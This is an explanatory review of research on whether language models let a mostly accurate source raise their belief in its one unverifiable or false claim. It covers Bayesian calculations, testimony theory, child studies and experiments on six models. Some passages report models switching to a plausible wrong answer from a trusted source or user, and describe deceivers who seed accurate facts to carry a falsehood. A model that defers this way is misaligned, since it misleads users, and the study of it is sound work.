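# Does a mostly accurate source make a language model believe its one false claim?

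## The question, and how much trust a good record earns

Language models often answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages that look relevant to the user's question, on the web or in a private collection, and puts them in the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from them. This gives the model recent and specialised information that its training did not include, but it also exposes the model to any mistakes in the passages.

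Suppose a user asks a language model whether a certain blood-pressure drug also slows hearing loss, and the model's search returns one web page. The page makes twenty claims about the drug. Nineteen, such as the year of approval, the manufacturer and the usual dose, agree with the official label. The twentieth is that the drug slows hearing loss, and nobody has run a trial that would settle it. Should the nineteen correct claims make the model more willing to accept the twentieth, and if so, by how much?

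The hearing-loss claim is the *target claim*, the one the model may or may not accept. It is also an *unverifiable claim*, because the evidence available to the model neither supports nor contradicts it. In other cases the target claim is false. For a language model, "belief" means only the probability it gives a claim, or its readiness to repeat the claim in an answer. Its *prior* is the belief or answer it has before it sees the source's claim. The model can set its belief by the evidence for this particular claim, which is *per-claim trust*, or by how reliable it judges the page to be, which is *per-source trust*. Systems designed for per-claim trust usually start with *claim decomposition*, which splits a text into small statements to check separately.

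The page's *track record* is the share of its checked claims that were right, whether the model sees each check or only a percentage. *Transfer* is any change in the model's belief in the target claim caused by the accuracy of the other claims. Transfer is *laundering* when it is larger than the record justifies for that claim, whether or not the claim is true. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that a reader who trusts a claim is well calibrated if nothing they know gives them reason to doubt it, even when it turns out to be wrong. The same standard suits a model. A model that accepts a falsehood on good evidence is unlucky, but one that launders a claim has misused the evidence even if its belief happens to be true.

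### Why some transfer is rational

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs beliefs about a speaker's reliability, or whether it is enough that the speaker is reliable. This is one of the main questions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Everyone has to rely on other people's word, and Kubsch describes the problem this creates for scientists. If they trust all of one another's results, they let mistakes into their own work, but checking everything would mean doing all the work alone.

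People manage this bind with a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation, which Sperber, Clément and colleagues call epistemic vigilance (*Epistemic Vigilance*, 2010). Some of these mechanisms assess the source (whom to believe) and others assess the content (what to believe). To assess content, people compare a new statement with the background beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it. If you thought Gil was in his early twenties and Lucy tells you he must be in his early thirties, you have to give up either your estimate or some of your confidence in Lucy.

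Content vigilance is of little use with the hearing-loss claim. The model may assign the claim a low probability, but it has no information that contradicts it. Strict per-claim trust would therefore leave the model's estimate at its prior, and only trust in the source could change it. This is why the two kinds of trust differ most clearly on unverifiable claims.

According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent. The same person can be competent on only some topics, or honest with only some audiences. Their example is Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Source vigilance should therefore involve adjusting trust to the topic, audience and circumstances. This takes mental effort, and people often rely instead on a general impression of trustworthiness, which takes less. A model that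 formed one overall judgment of the drug page would be taking the same shortcut.

### What nineteen correct claims are worth

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a page's record justifies trusting its next claim. If a reader knows nothing about the page's accuracy, and so treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), then after k out of n checked claims turn out right, the expected accuracy on the next claim is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A page with 19 right out of 19 gets 20/21, or 0.95, and a page with 19 right out of 20 gets 20/22, or 0.91. The second page is the better example because few real sources are free of errors.

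When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether the drug slows hearing loss, a page with an accuracy of 0.91 is ten times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. The reader should therefore multiply the prior odds by ten. A claim that started at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53%. The spotless page would raise the same claim's probability to 69%.

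So a very good record should raise the reader's confidence in the claim a lot, but only to about even odds. A model that assigned 91% confidence to the hearing-loss claim because the page is 91% accurate would be ignoring how unlikely the claim was to begin with. That mistake alone can produce laundering, without any deception or misjudgment of the page. Some retrieval systems use much the same arithmetic to turn a source's estimated accuracy into votes.

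The 53% depends on assumptions that probably don't hold for the drug page. One is that all the claims are of the same kind. Copying an approval date from a label is easier than finding out what a drug does to hearing, so a page can be excellent on dates and still very unreliable on medical effects. If there is only an even chance that the record bears on medical effects, and the page is otherwise no better than a coin toss, its expected accuracy on the target claim is halfway between 0.91 and 0.50, or about 0.70. The odds then rise by a factor of 2.4 instead of ten, which takes the claim's probability from 10% to about 21%.

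Part of that drop comes from the claim itself. A page that was right 91% of the time about medical effects would assert a claim with a 10% chance of being true only about 17% of the time, whereas a page that guessed by coin toss would assert it half the time. Once the page makes the claim, the chance that its record applies to this kind of claim falls from 50% to about 26%.

Deciding how much a source's record on one kind of claim should count for another kind takes judgment, since no formula gives the answer. McGrew, in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, takes it as given that track records matter, but adds that other things are rarely equal because of the problem of deciding which past cases resemble the present one (the reference class problem). Children seem to use a rule of thumb. In developmental research that Guan (2026) cites in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, they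 generalize a source's expertise narrowly and its incompetence broadly.

The calculation also assumes that errors are equally common in checkable and uncheckable claims. There is reason to doubt this even for honest sources. Writers take more care over a date that any reader can look up, and editors catch visible mistakes or fix them after complaints. Checkable claims therefore end up more accurate than uncheckable ones, so a record based on them overstates the accuracy of the uncheckable ones.

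The last assumption is that nobody chooses where to lie. A deceiver who wants people to believe the hearing-loss claim has good reason to get the other nineteen right. Suppose honest pages are right 99% of the time and the reader thinks beforehand that one page in ten belongs to a deceiver. An honest page has an 83% chance of passing nineteen checks without an error, and the deceiver's page is certain to pass. After a clean record, the chance that the page belongs to a deceiver is 12%, slightly higher than before. If the deceiver always asserts the wrong answer where nobody can check, the claim that started at 10% ends up with about a 43% chance of being true. Without the nineteen correct claims, it would have ended up at about 48%. The clean record doesn't help the claim, because honest pages and deceivers' pages are both likely to have one.

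A source's motive can matter more than its overall accuracy, even when the source is not a practised deceiver. McGrew describes a woman who announces the winner of a 100-ticket lottery. Her brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her to make her name it. She also has scruples and fears the law, so her overall chance of telling the truth is still about 75%. If she names her brother's ticket, the probability that it won is only about 8%. If she names ticket 2, against her own interest, the probability that it won is about 83%. Using her overall reliability for both announcements would greatly overstate the chance that her brother's ticket won.

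### Models in which the claim also counts against the source

The basic calculation sets the page's accuracy from its record, before the reader sees the target claim. In other models, built by philosophers and psychologists, a source lends credibility to a claim, and a surprising claim also lowers trust in the source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best known, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann and one by Erik Olsson.

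Bovens and Hartmann allow only two kinds of source. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which asserts the claim with some fixed probability *a* whatever the facts. Write h for the prior probability of the claim and r for the prior probability that the source is reliable. When the source asserts the claim, the new values are:

- belief in the claim: h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]
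- trust in the source: hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

If the reader is 80% sure that the source is reliable, *a* is one half, and the claim has a prior of 10%, then belief in the claim rises to 50% and trust in the source falls to 44%. With a prior of 90%, trust would rise to 88%. Trust rises when the claim's prior is above *a* and falls when it is below.

This description captures something that a fixed record leaves out, but it fits a *mostly* accurate source poorly. It assumes that a reliable source never errs, so a single proven mistake among twenty claims shows that the source is a randomiser and makes its word on anything else worthless. McGrew similarly objects that almost no real witness is perfect, even one with a good record, and that what an imperfect witness says nearly always bears some relation to the truth.

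Olsson's model fits the drug page better. It keeps a distribution over possible accuracies, from always right through random to always wrong, and each report shifts both the distribution and the belief in the claim. The belief update uses the distribution's mean, as in the 53% calculation, but the page's expected accuracy now changes too. If a page has been right 19 times out of 20, asserting a claim with a 10% prior probability lowers its expected accuracy only from 0.91 to 0.89. A long record makes trust hard to shift, so one odd claim should lower trust in a good page only slightly.

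The record has this steadying effect only if somebody has checked the claims. Following Hahn and others, Merdes and colleagues distinguish outcome-based estimates of reliability, which compare past reports with known results, from expectation-based ones, which compare reports with what the hearer already believes. In their simulations, agents that received ten reports from one source and revised their trust by expectation alone judged the truth hardly better than an agent that kept its trust fixed at about two thirds. An agent that began with mild trust and no other knowledge never detected a systematic liar, even in Olsson's model, which allows for liars. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of source reliability when there is no record of checked outcomes.

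A language model reading a web page is often in that position. Unless the system gives it a search tool or a list of outcomes, it can compare the nineteen claims only with what it learned in training. Its record of the page's accuracy then partly measures how well the page agrees with what the model already believes. Where its training was right, agreement and accuracy are the same, but on subjects it knows badly, a page that shares its mistakes will look accurate.

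How much a good record can support a surprising claim also depends on why the claim is improbable. McGrew separates claims that are improbable merely because they are specific, such as a neighbour walking a collie called Daisy, from claims that are improbable "by type", such as a neighbour walking an elephant called Daisy. If a witness who is right 75% of the time announces that ticket 1 won a fair lottery with 100 tickets, the probability that it did rises from 1% to 75%. The witness loses no credibility, since any other announcement would have been equally improbable. Similarly, if the blemished page gives one of a hundred equally likely values for some quantity, the probability of that value rises from 1% to 91%. If the page asserts a yes-or-no claim that starts at 1%, the probability rises to only 9%. A model may therefore be right to accept an exact but unremarkable dose on the page's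 authority, but accepting the hearing-loss claim as readily would be laundering.

Implausible reports usually earn less confidence, but when several independent witnesses agree, a less plausible report can earn more confidence than a more plausible one. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses such reports, which are "too odd not to be true". Copied web pages are not independent, so their agreement does not have this effect.

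People behave roughly as these models describe. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 131 volunteers rated the reliability of people such as "Michael, who is a clinical nurse specialist", before and after hearing them make a claim. A plausible claim (that lots to drink is good for a severe cough) raised ratings by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An implausible one (that valium is good for a severe cough) lowered them by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the plausible claim raised ratings again, but the fall after the implausible one was too small and uncertain to draw a conclusion from.

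Another of their experiments comes close to the question about the drug page. Participants read that Michael had made either the plausible or the implausible claim about coughs, and later that he had said a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the Fluentem claim. Across five such scenarios and 416 people, the second claim scored 0.64 points higher after a plausible first claim than after an implausible one. Trust therefore transferred between claims even though nobody had mentioned reliability. Most of the difference seems to have come from a loss of trust after the implausible claim. Compared with ratings from people who saw only the second claim, ratings were just 0.09 points higher after a plausible first claim and 0.56 points lower after an implausible one, though neither comparison was conclusive by the standard Collins and colleagues had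 set. One plausible remark is also much weaker evidence of reliability than nineteen checked facts.

### Four reasons a model might accept the claim

When a model repeats a false or unverifiable claim from an accurate page, the page's accuracy is one possible explanation, but three others predict the same answer.

The model may defer to whatever is in its prompt. Developers build RAG systems to answer from the supplied text, and a model that does so faithfully will repeat the twentieth claim whether or not the other nineteen are true. Researchers have long argued over whether people do something similar. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had participants learn invented facts, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those he distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people accept first and reject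 later. Sperber and colleagues are unconvinced, because the falsity of such statements had no implications and participants therefore had no reason to be vigilant. Later experiments with statements whose falsity mattered did not find automatic acceptance.

The claim may also be plausible on its own. If the model would have given the hearing-loss claim a 60% probability without seeing the page, we learn little from its acceptance about how it treats sources. This is especially a risk when researchers write false claims to sound natural.

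The model may also fail to notice an error, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models that could detect an impossible statistic in isolation gave it nearly as much weight as a valid one when it appeared among several conflicting sources. Their results also suggest that models give a source more weight for its presentation, since a description of sound-looking methods alone raised its influence. This is a kind of per-source trust, but it doesn't count as transfer because it doesn't depend on the source's track record.

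The four explanations part company once the neighbouring claims change.

| Why the model accepts the target claim | If its neighbours become inaccurate | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from the source's record | Belief falls | Belief grows as the record gets longer or better |
| Deference to the prompt | Belief stays high | An unsigned note with no record works as well |
| The claim's own plausibility | Belief stays about the same | Belief is similar with no page at all |
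| Failure to notice an error | Belief stays high | Belief falls when the model examines the claim alone |

In practice a model may do several of these things at once, and then the answer is a matter of how much each contributes.

### The comparison that isolates transfer

The cleanest experiment repeats the target claim word for word and changes only the accuracy of the claims around it. In one version of the drug page the other nineteen claims are right, and in the second many of them are wrong. Topic, length, style, source name and the target claim's position stay fixed. The experimenter asks the model for the probability of the target claim in each version, and transfer is the difference between the two probabilities. A yes-or-no answer would be less useful, because the model's probability can rise from 10% to 45% while its answer stays no.

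The neighbouring claims should bear on the target claim only through what they reveal about the source. If one of them correctly describes how the drug protects small blood vessels in the ear, it is direct evidence about hearing, and belief in the target claim ought to rise even if the rest of the page is worthless. The model must also be able to tell the accurate neighbours from the inaccurate ones, either from its own knowledge or because the prompt includes the outcomes. If it can't, a result of no transfer means only that the model couldn't tell how accurate the source was.

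A third version of the page, containing only the target claim, is worth the extra trials. Without it, a gap in belief between the accurate and inaccurate pages could come entirely from distrust of the inaccurate one, as most of it seems to have done in the Fluentem experiment. There is laundering only if the accurate page raises belief above the level for the claim alone, and by more than its accuracy justifies.

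A model's final answers alone can mislead us about what it believes. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on mathematical word problems with worked explanations. The model answered 97% correctly when the explanation was right, and 96% when the original sentences were followed by negated versions of half of them. When every sentence was negated, it answered about 17% correctly. So the true sentences outweighed the false ones, which looks like the opposite of laundering. But each false sentence appeared alongside the true sentence it contradicted, whereas an unverifiable claim has no true sentence beside it to contradict it. The score also doesn't show how far the model believed any one false sentence.

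Guan comes closest to the ideal design with language models, keeping each target claim identical and varying only the forecasting record of the person who endorses it. Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only how much trust transfers from the record to the claim. Calling that transfer laundering also requires a benchmark for how much trust the record justifies. Suppose a model's belief in a claim rises from 10% to 50% because it appears on a page with a record of 19 right out of 20. That is about what the record justifies if all the claims are of the same kind. If there is only an even chance that the record applies to the claim, 50% is more than double what the record justifies.

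## A forecaster's record and claims nobody can check

Guan set the experiment in Harrow, an invented farming village of about three hundred people on a river. Every week two villagers, Oren and Teo, each give a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot at Sunday's reading. Each prompt contains a log of the past twenty weeks, with both forecasts next to the recorded outcome. One man was right in 18 of those weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than chance. The better record belongs to Oren in some prompts and Teo in others, so that the names don't bias the results.

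One of them then says what caused an event in the village, and the model rates how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Guan wrote eight events, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation.

| Event | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|
| A fever every summer | It starts in the goat pens on the east bank | The spirits of the burial ground send it |
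| A blight in the orchard | It came in on seed from the market town | The spirit of the orchard sent it |
| Small sheep on the north pasture | A plant grows in the grass there | The spirit of the north ridge stunts them |
| A crack in the mill wall | The ground is slowly settling | The spirit that lives in the mill made it |
| A children's cough every winter | Smoke from the forge carries it | Spirits that walk the lanes bring it |
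| One family's cattle escaped a sickness | They grazed apart from the other herds | The spirits of the ridge protected them |
| A cracked bell | Someone rang it too hard in the cold | The spirit of a dead person struck it |
| Hens that stopped laying | A fox comes to the yard at night | The spirit of the old henwife unsettles them |

In separate prompts, the better forecaster makes the claim, the worse forecaster makes it, or nobody does. Guan never reveals the true cause, so nobody can check any of the sixteen explanations. The main measure, the *source contrast*, is the model's rating when the better forecaster makes the claim minus its rating when the worse one does. If the model judged strictly claim by claim, the contrast would be zero, because the claim's wording is identical in both prompts.

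The six models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each answered 1,200 different prompts twice in the main version of the experiment.

### How far the record carried

All six models could use the log. When Guan asked which man they would consult, they chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time. Their average estimates of how many weeks he forecast correctly ranged from 14.25 for GPT-5 to 18, the correct number, for three other models.

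The table gives the source contrasts in points. The "other river claims" are eleven statements about the river's past or hidden features, such as the claim that the ford was deeper before the villagers built the bridge.

| Model | New river forecasts | Other river claims | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
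| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Five models rated a natural cause 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster proposed it. For spiritual causes, the difference was under 6 points in every model. The difference was larger for natural causes than for spiritual ones on all eight events in Haiku, Sonnet and DeepSeek, and on six of the eight in GPT-5 and Qwen, so a single odd event doesn't explain the gap. Llama rated the better forecaster's claims higher when they were about next Sunday's river level, but showed almost no difference on anything else, even other facts about the same river.

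Guan also had the two men make claims about the world outside Harrow. Scientific statements, such as that the moon causes tides, started between 77 and 89 and moved little. Religious statements, such as that God answers prayer, started between 27 and 45, so they had plenty of room to move. The contrast on the religious statements was under 5 points in either direction in four models, 10.7 points in GPT-5, and 31.5 points in DeepSeek.

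### What a Bayesian reader would do

By the rule from the previous section, a forecaster who was right 18 times out of 20 has an expected accuracy of 19/22, or 86%, and one who was right 10 times out of 20 has an expected accuracy of 11/22, or 50%. A source that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions provides no information. A claim that starts at 50% should therefore rise to 86% if the better forecaster makes it and stay at 50% if the worse one does, a contrast of 36 points. The contrast varies with the starting point, from only 20 points for a claim that starts at 5% to a maximum of 43 points for one that starts at 28%.

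A forecaster's record applies most directly to new forecasts, and no model gave the record too much weight when judging those. Sonnet and Qwen came close to the Bayesian figure, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record about half the weight they should have.

For the causes of fevers and blights, 36 points is a much rougher benchmark, because it assumes that a forecaster who is good at predicting river levels is equally good at explaining village events. A reader who gives that a 50% chance should show a contrast of 18 points. At an even prior, the contrasts of the five models that transferred trust correspond to a 50% to 83% chance that the record is relevant.

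The benchmark also treats each cause as a yes-or-no question, but the summer fever could have started in many places. Suppose there are ten equally likely causes, and the better forecaster knows the answer 73% of the time and otherwise guesses. That would give him his 86% on yes-or-no questions. With ten causes, he would name the right one about 75% of the time, and the worse forecaster, who always guesses, would name it 10% of the time. The contrast should then be 65 points. So a contrast of 25 could be too large or too small, depending on which assumption matters more.

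On balance, the natural-cause results look like reasonable, limited transfer, though probably a little too much. A man who is right 18 weeks out of 20 pays attention and reports honestly, which should count for something when he says there is a fox in the henyard, but for much less when he says that a blight three years ago came in on seed from another town. An 83% chance that the river record bears on such claims seems too high.

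Comparing a model's contrasts across topics avoids some of the guesswork about how large they should be. If a model trusted the forecaster only as far as his record was relevant, the contrast should shrink as claims move away from river levels. It did in Haiku, Sonnet and Qwen, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the record slightly more weight on claims about goat pens and cracked bells than on claims about the river. This comparison is loose, because contrasts also depend on how likely each claim seemed beforehand. DeepSeek's result on religion is harder to justify. Its contrast was 31.5 points, about four fifths of what a reader would show if they thought river forecasts fully tested a man's knowledge of God. That is laundering, although the figure rests on six statements and one answer per prompt.

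Any difference in belief between the sources' claims may also come partly from distrust of the worse forecaster, as in the Fluentem experiment. But hearing a claim from a forecaster who does no better than chance shouldn't make anyone believe it less.

### Irrelevant record or impossible claim?

The contrasts on spiritual causes may be tiny because the models treated a river record as irrelevant to what spirits do. Or there may be a *floor effect*, where the models rated the claims as so improbable that no endorser could raise the rating. With no endorser, the average rating for spiritual claims ranged from 0.0 for Qwen to 7.0 for DeepSeek.

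Under Bayes' rule, a reader who took the record as fully relevant would raise the probability of a claim from 5% to 25% on the better forecaster's word. Sonnet and GPT-5 both started at about 5%, but their contrasts were −0.1 and 3.5, so a low starting point can't fully explain their results. Qwen started at zero, so no amount of trust in the speaker could have changed its estimate.

Guan tested the two explanations by changing the village in the instructions. The model now played a lifelong resident of Harrow, where everyone knows that the river, the mill and the orchard have their own spirits. Spiritual claims with no endorser now started between 26 and 63, well above the floor. If the floor had been limiting the contrast, the contrast should have increased sharply.

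| Model | Spiritual claim, no endorser | Contrast, natural causes | Contrast, spiritual causes | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 | Irrelevant record |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 45.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 | Irrelevant record |
| GPT-5 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 9.2 | Irrelevant record |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 4.8 | Irrelevant record, less clearly |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.1 | 14.8 | 18.4 | Floor effect |
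| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.8 | −0.6 | 4.4 | Neither, since it hardly transfers trust at all |

Sonnet is the most convincing case. With no endorser, it now rated spiritual causes nearly as likely as natural ones (45 against 53), yet the better forecaster's endorsement had four times as much effect on its ratings of natural causes. In contrast, once Qwen rated spirits as possible, the forecaster's endorsement affected its ratings of spiritual causes as much as any others.

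The instructions gave the model a new world and a new character at the same time, so it might have been playing a believing villager rather than reasoning about what the log proved. Haiku behaved oddly in this version, lowering its belief in a spiritual claim whenever either man endorsed it. Every model except Sonnet also answered each prompt only once. Guan proposes a cleaner experiment in which one villager earns a record on natural causes and the other on spiritual causes, and both then endorse the same claims.

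### How the forecaster says he does it

In some prompts, Guan kept the log the same but added a sentence about the better forecaster's method. The forecaster said either that he read a marked post in the water every morning or that a river spirit showed him what would happen.

Crediting the spirit lowered trust in the forecaster on natural causes in every model. The contrast was lower than with the marked post by between 5 points in Haiku and 18 in DeepSeek. In GPT-5 it fell to −4.7, a slight preference for the coin-tosser. On spiritual causes, the contrast rose only in Qwen, by 1.1 points, and fell in the other five models.

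This is mostly sensible. A man can forecast a river well and still be wrong about why he succeeds, and that error is a reason to trust him less about what causes fevers. Even the marked post reduced his credit on natural causes in some models, from 20.2 to 11.5 points in GPT-5 and from 30.3 to 23.2 in DeepSeek. That is reasonable too, because he could forecast well by reading a post, without having good general judgment. In Qwen, though, the post raised his credit from 18.2 to 26.0.

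To test whether the penalty was specific to spirits, Guan ran a third version in which the man credited an "intuitive sense" of the river. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised intuition less than the spirit. Haiku and Qwen penalised it slightly more, so they may penalise any method that nobody can check.

The river spirit helped the forecaster in only one case. In the village where spirits exist, Sonnet's contrast on spiritual causes was 3.0 when the forecaster read the post and 14.4 when the spirit guided him. For all eight events, the switch from post to spirit favored his claim about the spiritual cause over his claim about the natural one. Sonnet's response seems to have depended on what the record was evidence of, which a score of 18 out of 20 doesn't show on its own.

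Children also care how a person came to be right. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough* (Einav and Robinson, 2011), four- and five-year-olds chose between two people who had both answered accurately. The children were more likely to seek new information from the one who had answered unaided than from the one who had always needed help.

### What children do with a track record

Guan's design builds on studies of selective trust in young children. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds films of two women naming familiar objects, such as a ball or a shoe, one more accurately than the other. The women then gave conflicting made-up names, such as "toma" and "danu", for objects the children had never seen, and the experimenter asked the children which name was right.

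Four-year-olds favoured the more accurate of two women in every combination that Pasquini and colleagues tried, including when one was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the women had a perfect record. They chose at random when the better one had made one mistake in four and the other had always been wrong. They seem to have treated one error as disqualifying, much as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. The language models in Harrow differed from the three-year-olds, since the better forecaster kept his advantage despite two errors in twenty.

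Seven children also accepted a name they could have known was wrong. In one trial, both women misnamed a familiar object, and these children generally picked the name given by the woman who had been right before.

Moving from known objects to unknown ones doesn't change the task, so it corresponds to the new river forecasts and not to the goat pens. Koenig and Jaswal (2011), in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, tested a larger change, from dogs to artifacts. They introduced three- and four-year-olds to an animal doctor who knew a great deal about dogs and to a woman who knew less. Among children who remembered which was which, those choosing whom to trust on the names of new dogs preferred the expert 64% of the time. For the names of unfamiliar artifacts, the figure was 44%, which is not reliably different from chance. When one woman had made mistakes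 about dogs, however, the children avoided her on artifacts as well.

Five of Guan's models were therefore more trusting than these children. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenter had told the children that the woman's expertise was in dogs, whereas readers of the Harrow log have to work out what kind of skill it demonstrates. Koenig and Jaswal also based their percentages on only 12 children for dogs and 14 for artifacts.

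Children may have one more safeguard that Guan didn't look for in models. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026), one character spoke only in tautologies, which are always true but taught the children nothing. The other made informative claims that the children couldn't check. By the age of five, children consistently preferred to learn from the informative character. All the forecasts in Harrow are of similar difficulty, so the experiment can't show whether a model similarly discounts a web page full of easy facts.

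### A log with the outcomes filled in

Eight events make a small sample, and a rating out of 100 doesn't show what a model would tell a user. A model that rates the goat-pen explanation at 70 might still write that nobody knows where the fever comes from. But the biggest difference between Harrow and ordinary retrieval is that a web page doesn't come with a log of its past claims and how each one turned out.

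In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing how several other models, their "peers", had answered five earlier ones. The history had no answer key, so a model had to use its own knowledge to work out who had been right. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer at least 93% of the time when three peers were deceptive and one was always right.

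Zhou and colleagues first trained two small models on prompts that contained both the peers' records and their new answers. Then they reversed the roles of two peers, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong and the one with the terrible record was right. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy never fell by more than 11 points. When both peers were wrong, it fell by 30 to 68 points. The models mostly deferred to whatever answers were in the prompt, and the record made little difference.

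As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the task. The model first reads only the history and summarizes who is reliable, then answers the new question with the summary in view. With this method, the models did use the peer's record, which helped when the peer was right and hurt when it was wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash was right 85.6% of the time by itself and 96.7% of the time with a reliable peer. After the reversal, when the trusted peer was wrong, its accuracy fell to 46.7%. On about four questions in ten, it gave up an answer that it would probably have got right alone, because the peer had a good history. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, but it had also gained less from the reliable peer.

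Here an accurate source made a model accept false claims that it could have rejected. Whether Gemini relied on the peer too much is less clear. Five right answers out of five give an expected accuracy of 6/7, or 86%, which is almost exactly Gemini's own score. When two equally accurate sources disagree, deferring half the time isn't foolish. Still, a model can usually distinguish, to some degree, its confident answers from its uncertain ones, and it should keep the confident ones.

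Some experiments include a history in the prompt but don't measure the effect of accuracy. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), a peer earns trust by agreeing with the model's earlier answers, whether or not those answers were right.

The models Guan tested were also well behind the frontier when the results appeared in November 2026. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama ran with reasoning switched off. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested several newer models on 324 scenarios in which a model decides whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The prompts state how the partners behave, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice for each decision exactly. In one scenario, a partner's results on one kind of job carry no information about another kind. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best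 choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62%, and Haiku 4.5, which Guan also tested, in 58%.

The weaker models often misjudged how much weight to give a partner's history. When Chu and Huang varied that history, Sonnet 5 changed its decision in every case where it should have and in none where it shouldn't have, but after a partner's success it sometimes paid for protection it didn't need. Sol's score shows that a recent model can use a track record almost perfectly when it is told what the record is evidence of. In Harrow the model has to infer that itself, so we can't predict from Sol's score how far it would believe a forecaster with a good record on the river who makes a claim about the goat pens.

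## Models told how often a source has been right

In Harrow, the models had to count a forecaster's hits and misses before they could use them. A prompt can instead state a source's accuracy as a percentage. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with real news outlets, distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to apply a correct judgment. When the prompt states the accuracy, the model has little left to misjudge, so most mistakes must come from how it uses the number.

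A model can easily *respond* to a source's stated reliability without *weighting* it correctly, or the reverse. It responds if it follows the source more often when told the source has been right more often. It weights the reliability correctly if its belief moves as far as Bayes' rule requires.

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions. The model first answers a question by itself, then answers it again in a new prompt where a source with a stated accuracy names one of the options. If that option is wrong, it serves as the false target claim, which the model can weigh against its own answer.

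### Switching to a plausible wrong answer

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They kept the questions that a model got right unaided, and used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find the most plausible wrong option for each. A source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90% then endorsed that option. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models switched to the wrong answer.

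The models also responded to descriptions of a source that gave no accuracy rate. They followed a false claim most often from an expert or a textbook, less often from the user, and least often from an unnamed friend or stranger. When a professor and the user supported different wrong answers, a model that gave up its own answer usually chose the professor's.

Models that adopt a user's false beliefs, a tendency researchers call *factual sycophancy*, seem to treat a claim in the prompt as evidence, whoever makes it, and to give some claims more weight than they deserve. Researchers often explain the tendency as an attempt to please. Shapira and colleagues tested this explanation by telling models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the models followed the user's mistakes about as often as before.

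### Resisting false claims and accepting corrections

A model that resists users' mistakes may also resist corrections if the same tendency makes it accept both good and bad claims. To check this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or a credible source endorse the right answer. These questions made up half of the set.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
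|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus looks far safer only if we ignore the many corrections from experts, textbooks and tools that it rejected along with users' mistakes. Sonnet's 98% doesn't show good judgment either, because half of the suggestions it accepted were false.

Opus may be more confident in its own answers and therefore harder for any source to persuade. Comparing the same model under different instructions avoids that problem. Shapira and colleagues told models to question the user's claims, without mentioning any other source. The models then followed both users and credible sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models).

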